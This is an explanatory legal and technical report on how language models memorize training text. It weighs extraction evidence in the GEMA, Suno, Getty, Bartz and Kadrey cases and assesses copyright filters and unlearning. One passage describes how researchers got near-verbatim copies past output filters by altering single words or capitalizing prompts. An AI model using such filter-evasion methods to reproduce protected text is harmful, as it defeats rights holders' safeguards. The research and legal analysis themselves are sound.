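The ratio of data to parameters is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show whether a model has memorized a particular record. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 200 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the law of Morris and colleagues predicts that membership inference on the average passage is no better than guessing, yet the model can reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The prediction is only about the average passage, so a controller who relies on the ratio still has to show that the person's record isn't an exception.

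Differential privacy is the only item in the table that limits attacks nobody has tried. The EDPB names it as a suitable technique but doesn't set a value for ε, and an authority might reasonably doubt that letting an attacker's belief rise from 50% to 88% is insignificant. The unit it protects is a bigger problem, because the legal test concerns a person, whose details may be spread over many sequences. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user's data as a whole would be better where developers know which data belongs to whom. A hospital training on its own patients' files could do this, but a developer training on web pages usually can't tell which pages concern the same person.

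## Showing compliance with copyright law

Copyright law raises three separate questions about a book and a model, and each requires different evidence: whether the developer unlawfully copied the book to train the model, whether the model itself contains a copy, and whether the model's output copies the book.

| Legal question | Most useful evidence | What this evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
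| Copying to train | Records of what the corpus contained and how the developer got it | Whether the model memorized anything |
| A copy in the model | Extraction coverage of the book, including near matches, with the same test on unseen text | How easy extraction has to be before a court calls the model a copy |
| A copy in the output | What the whole service produces at its normal settings, with its filters on | What the parameters still encode |

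### Copying in order to train

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on copyrighted books was fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Memorization was not decisive in either case. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge assumed that the model held compressed copies of the books, but the plaintiffs did not claim that Anthropic's chatbot had given copies to users. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, according to the evidence, Llama would produce no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed to extract the text. The judge stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of market harm.

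The 50-word finding shows how much a court's view can depend on the extraction method. Cooper and colleagues later used the first sentence of "The Case for Reparations", an essay by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs, to get Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce about 10,000 words of it.

On 29 September 2026, the federal Third Circuit appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on material from Westlaw, a Thomson Reuters product, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). The lower court had ruled against Ross mainly because it was building a competing product. Ross's tool found existing court opinions and did not write text, so memorization had little bearing on the case. The judges emphasized that the case did not concern generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI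 Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes.

The next major US ruling could come from New York, where a federal court has combined lawsuits by newspapers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. In October 2026, the court was receiving arguments on summary judgment, which would decide issues without a trial. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) argues that the judge should assess the purpose of training by what the models output under realistic conditions. If the judge agrees, samples of ordinary use will matter much more than extraction with long prefixes. Measuring memorization can't settle the dispute over the arguments made by the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Its brief argues that training serves no transformative purpose and that developers could buy licences in an existing market.

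### The Munich rulings

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that the model itself contained unlawful reproductions of them. Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. The lyrics were too long and complex for ChatGPT to have produced them by coincidence.
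2. Very simple prompts were enough, such as asking for the refrain of a named song. The lyrics must therefore have been in the model.
3. A work can be fixed in a form that people can perceive only indirectly. It made no difference that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters.

OpenAI objected that GEMA had not identified which data in the model made up the lyrics. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* explains that the court did not require this. According to the law firm CMS, it was enough that the model produced recognizable lyrics when prompted.

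EU law has an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them automatically. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court applied this exception to assembling the training data but not to training the model. OpenAI has appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

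The same court ruled on 31 July 2026 against Suno, a music-generation company that had trained on six well-known songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared storage in Suno's model to JPEG images and MP3 recordings, which discard some detail but still count as copies. The court also held Suno liable for training that took place in the United States.

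It is sound to infer from a model's output that its parameters contain the text, and extraction researchers make the same inference. But lyrics are an easy case because they are short, many websites carry them, and users ask for them by title. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* describes the Suno ruling as covering works that a model reproduces "on relatively simple prompts". Neither ruling therefore establishes how the court would treat a novel that takes a thousand tries to extract.

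### The English ruling

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. Getty Images, a picture agency, could not show that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom, so it argued instead that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The judge ruled that a model that does not store the works is not a copy of them. According to the evidence, the model's parameters did not directly store the pixels of the training images, and any one image had only a limited effect on the parameters.

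The argument that a model is too small to store its training images is convincing for the average image. Stability's former chief executive described training on 2 billion images to produce a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes, which leaves one or two bytes per image. But the model could still store some images, and researchers have extracted particular training images from Stable Diffusion. The argument is also weaker for a larger model trained on the same data, because it has more capacity per image.

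Lemley and Cooper point out that the English case involved a different model, medium and evidence. Both courts could therefore be right about the facts before them, although the Munich judges took a broader view of what counts as storing a work. Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

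### How US courts might decide

US judges have rejected the claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything it was trained on. But Lemley and Cooper find that no US court has yet decided whether a model contains a copy of a work it memorized. They predict that courts will find a copy only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. (Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, has represented AI companies in several of these cases, but had no clients when the article was finished.)

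Under US law, a copy is a material object in which a work is fixed, meaning that the object is stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce the work from it for more than a moment. The format doesn't matter, but the object must contain the work and not just be able to produce it. Lemley and Cooper compare models with more familiar software:

- A word processor can produce any *Harry Potter* novel, but only if someone types it in, so the program doesn't contain the novel.
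- A compressed music file contains the song, even if it has lost some detail, because opening the file is enough to play it.
- The game *No Man's Sky* generates planets as players reach them. A court would probably say that a planet nobody has visited is not yet fixed in the game.

These comparisons turn on how much of the work the user has to supply, and on whether the same work reliably comes back. Applied to language models, they suggest three outcomes:

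| What it takes to get the work | Example | Likely ruling |
|---|---|---|
| One short prompt, with the same result each time | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in Llama 3.1 70B | The model contains a copy |
| Hundreds or thousands of tries, most of which give other text | Works the model has memorized more weakly | Probably no copy |
| The work does not appear even after thousands of tries | *Sandman Slim* in Llama 3.1 70B | No copy |

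For the middle group, Lemley and Cooper argue that if the model contained the one output in 1,000 that matches the book, it would also have to contain the other 999. By the same reasoning, it would contain more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. They think it makes more sense to say that the model creates each text when someone prompts it.

If a model were found to contain a copy of a book, that copy could infringe even if nobody ever saw it and even if it covered only part of the book. The developer could still argue that the copying is too trivial to matter because users can't realistically get the text out. Courts have excused the copying of works that appear only fleetingly in the background of a film, but they have not applied this reasoning to a model. The developer could also claim fair use, for much the same reasons as in the training cases.

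### Objections to the ease-of-extraction test

One objection is that the test measures how hard it is to get a work out of the model, not whether the work is in it, and a book in a locked safe is still a copy. *The Files are in the Computer* describes a stricter view, under which any chance of reproducing the work is enough, and the US Copyright Office said in 2025 that anything contained in a model's parameters is a fixed copy. The argument about the other 999 outputs is also weaker than it first appears. The model might give the memorized text a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each alternative 1 in 100 million, which would make the book's words 100,000 times as likely as any alternative. Lemley and Cooper concede that this case makes their answer less clear.

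Ease of extraction also depends on the software that chooses the tokens. Beam search can return a passage every time even if sampling would produce it only once in 1,000 tries. The same passage could therefore fall into the first group or the second, and a court using this test would have to decide which method counts. This affects even the clearest example, *Harry Potter*. Lemley and Cooper write that its extraction probabilities exceed 95% throughout, but in the published book measurements only 43% of the text lies in suffixes with a probability of 50% or more. Beam search still recovered nearly all of the text.

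Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) make the opposite objection in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, which holds some information about the picture but needs separate software to build it. Lemley and Cooper answer that in extraction the model itself generates the text. The tests on unseen books support them, since the same procedure doesn't recover those books. Haviv and colleagues argue more convincingly that copyright should be concerned with expression that reaches people. Lemley and Cooper would also prefer a rule based on outputs, but doubt that it is current US law, because courts have found infringement in copies that nobody used.

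The test also makes compliance temporary. If researchers develop a better extraction method, a model that passed last year could fail this year without any change to its parameters. This seems unavoidable with any test based on extraction, so a developer should keep its old models and test results.

### Why filters miss close copies

An output can infringe whether or not the model counts as a copy. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that in November 2026, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested Google could be liable for Gemini chatbot answers that infringe copyright. In New York, the court has let plaintiffs go ahead with claims that OpenAI's outputs are too similar to their works.

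A related claim failed in another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, where programmers had complained that GitHub's coding assistant reproduced their code without attribution. Miller (2026) wrote for the court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that the assistant had created new works that never contained the attribution, rather than removing it from an existing copy. The ruling concerns a law about copyright notices, so it doesn't decide when an output infringes the copyright in the original code.

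Many companies try to prevent infringing outputs with a filter. A simple filter compares each reply with an index of protected text and blocks any reply that shares a long enough run of words. Suppose it blocks runs of 50 words or more, and a model reproduces a 500-word passage with every 40th word changed. The reply passes because its longest matching run is 39 words, although only 12 of the 500 words differ. Copyright infringement doesn't require an exact match, so this reply could easily infringe.

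Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) tested a stricter filter in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, which Lemley and Cooper cite. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a sequence of a set length from the training data. If so, the model has to choose another. This prevents every exact match of that length, but the model can change one word and then return to the original text. The team still got close copies, sometimes with the original prompt and sometimes after a small change to the prompt, such as writing it in capital letters.

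Lowering the limit catches more copies but also blocks common phrases, legal notices and legitimate quotations. A filter that allows for small differences in wording fits the legal standard better, but it takes more computation and still needs a cutoff. It would also miss a reply that copies a novel's characters and plot in new words, which can infringe too.

The number of copies that get past a filter can still depend on the size of the model:

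copies reaching users = copies the model generates × share the filter misses.

If a larger model generates protected passages four times as often and the filter still misses 2% of them, four times as many reach users. A low percentage can also amount to a large number of cases. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) mentions a disputed rate of 0.00012% for verbatim reproduction. If that were a share of all replies, a service sending a billion replies a day would reproduce training text 1,200 times a day.

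### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they meet this duty. Developers who sign its copyright chapter commit to:

- write, maintain and carry out a copyright policy;
- collect only web content that they can lawfully access;
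- respect machine-readable requests not to use content, such as those in a site's robots.txt file;
- take proportionate technical measures against infringing outputs, and prohibit infringing uses in their terms;
- name a contact for rights holders and handle their complaints.

The chapter sets no maximum for extraction coverage or extraction probability. Its measure on memorization concerns outputs, so a developer could meet it with a good filter and still have a model that the Munich court would call a copy. Signing the code therefore helps show compliance with the AI Act but does not resolve a copyright claim.

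### What a developer could show for one book

Suppose a novelist asks a company to remove a novel from a model that it runs on its own servers. The company could present the following evidence, with invented results:

| Evidence | Result | With a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage before removal, at the 0.1% threshold | 40%, against almost nothing for a later novel by the same author | Usually higher, and a smaller model's result is a poor guide |
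| Realistic prompts, with the filter off | No long passage from the book in 30,000 replies | The rate could rise, so the company has to test again |
| Filter performance | Misses 20 of 1,000 close copies | Has more copies to catch, possibly with different small changes |
| Coverage after removal | 0.5%, all of it widely quoted lines | The original probabilities are often higher, so removal may have to change the model more |
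| Coverage after removal and brief fine-tuning on other novels | 15% | No good evidence yet |

The prompts should include direct requests for the text, since GEMA succeeded with such prompts. If none of the 30,000 replies contains a long passage, the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 replies to such prompts would contain one. If users send a million such prompts a month, the model would produce at most about 100 of these passages, and the filter would let about two through. This is good evidence about outputs if the test prompts resemble real ones and the filter performs as well on real replies as on the test copies.

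The evidence about the model itself is weaker. Coverage of 0.5% would support a claim that the book is no longer easy to extract. But fine-tuning on other novels brings some of it back, so the parameters must still encode part of the text. The company could reply that fine-tuning produces a different model from the one it offers. A US court applying the ease-of-extraction test might accept this, since ordinary users would not get the text. The argument would be harder to reconcile with a rule based only on what the model stores.

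Testing one book is practical, but testing every book is much harder. Lemley and Cooper report that Cooper and colleagues used more than a year of processor time to test about 0.1% of Books3. At that rate, the whole collection would take more than 1,000 years on one processor, or a little over a month on 10,000. Lemley and Cooper call it infeasible to test a model on everything it was trained on. That is fair for a whole corpus, of which Books3 is a small part, but a large company could probably test the books most likely to be memorized. The compute needed per book also grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

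### What courts could order

A court that finds infringement can award damages and order changes to the model. US law allows judges to order the destruction of infringing copies, and the *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of all OpenAI and Microsoft models that incorporate its work. Lemley and Cooper think there are good reasons not to order this. US judges have some discretion, and could instead award damages or order that certain outputs be blocked.

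The Munich court ordered Suno to stop storing the six songs as parameters and to stop offering the model in Germany, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*. The order was not yet enforceable when JUVE Patent reported on it in *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*. If it takes effect, an output filter alone would not satisfy it, because the songs would remain in the parameters.

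A developer under such an order could get a licence, withdraw the model from the country, retrain it or try to unlearn the songs. Retraining gives the clearest proof of removal, but its cost grows with the size of the model, not with how much the developer copied. Judges who weigh hardship might therefore be more reluctant to order a developer to retrain a very large model, even though it may have memorized more. After approximate unlearning, the developer would have to persuade the court that it had removed the songs and not just suppressed them.

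### Why open-weight developers are in a different position

If a model contains a copy of a book, every copy of the model is also a copy of the book. A company that runs a model on its own servers makes a limited number of copies. An open-weight developer distributes a new copy with each download, and a business that downloads the model to its own server makes a copy too. Lemley and Cooper conclude that open-weight developers may face larger damages, but see no good policy reason to treat those developers more harshly.

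Open-weight developers also have fewer defences. They can't argue that a filter makes the text inaccessible, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without one, use beam search or fine-tune it. The EU code sets a lower standard for them on this point, since those who release open-source models can warn users against infringing uses in the documentation, although a warning doesn't change what the parameters contain.

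Evidence of memorization is easier to get against developers who release their model's weights. A publisher can download the model and measure how much of each of its books the model has memorized before deciding whether to sue. If the model is private, the publisher may need a court order to see the probabilities needed for this test. Open weights can also help a developer whose model has not memorized the book, because outsiders can check the result. Either way, the developer should run these tests before release, while it can still change the model.
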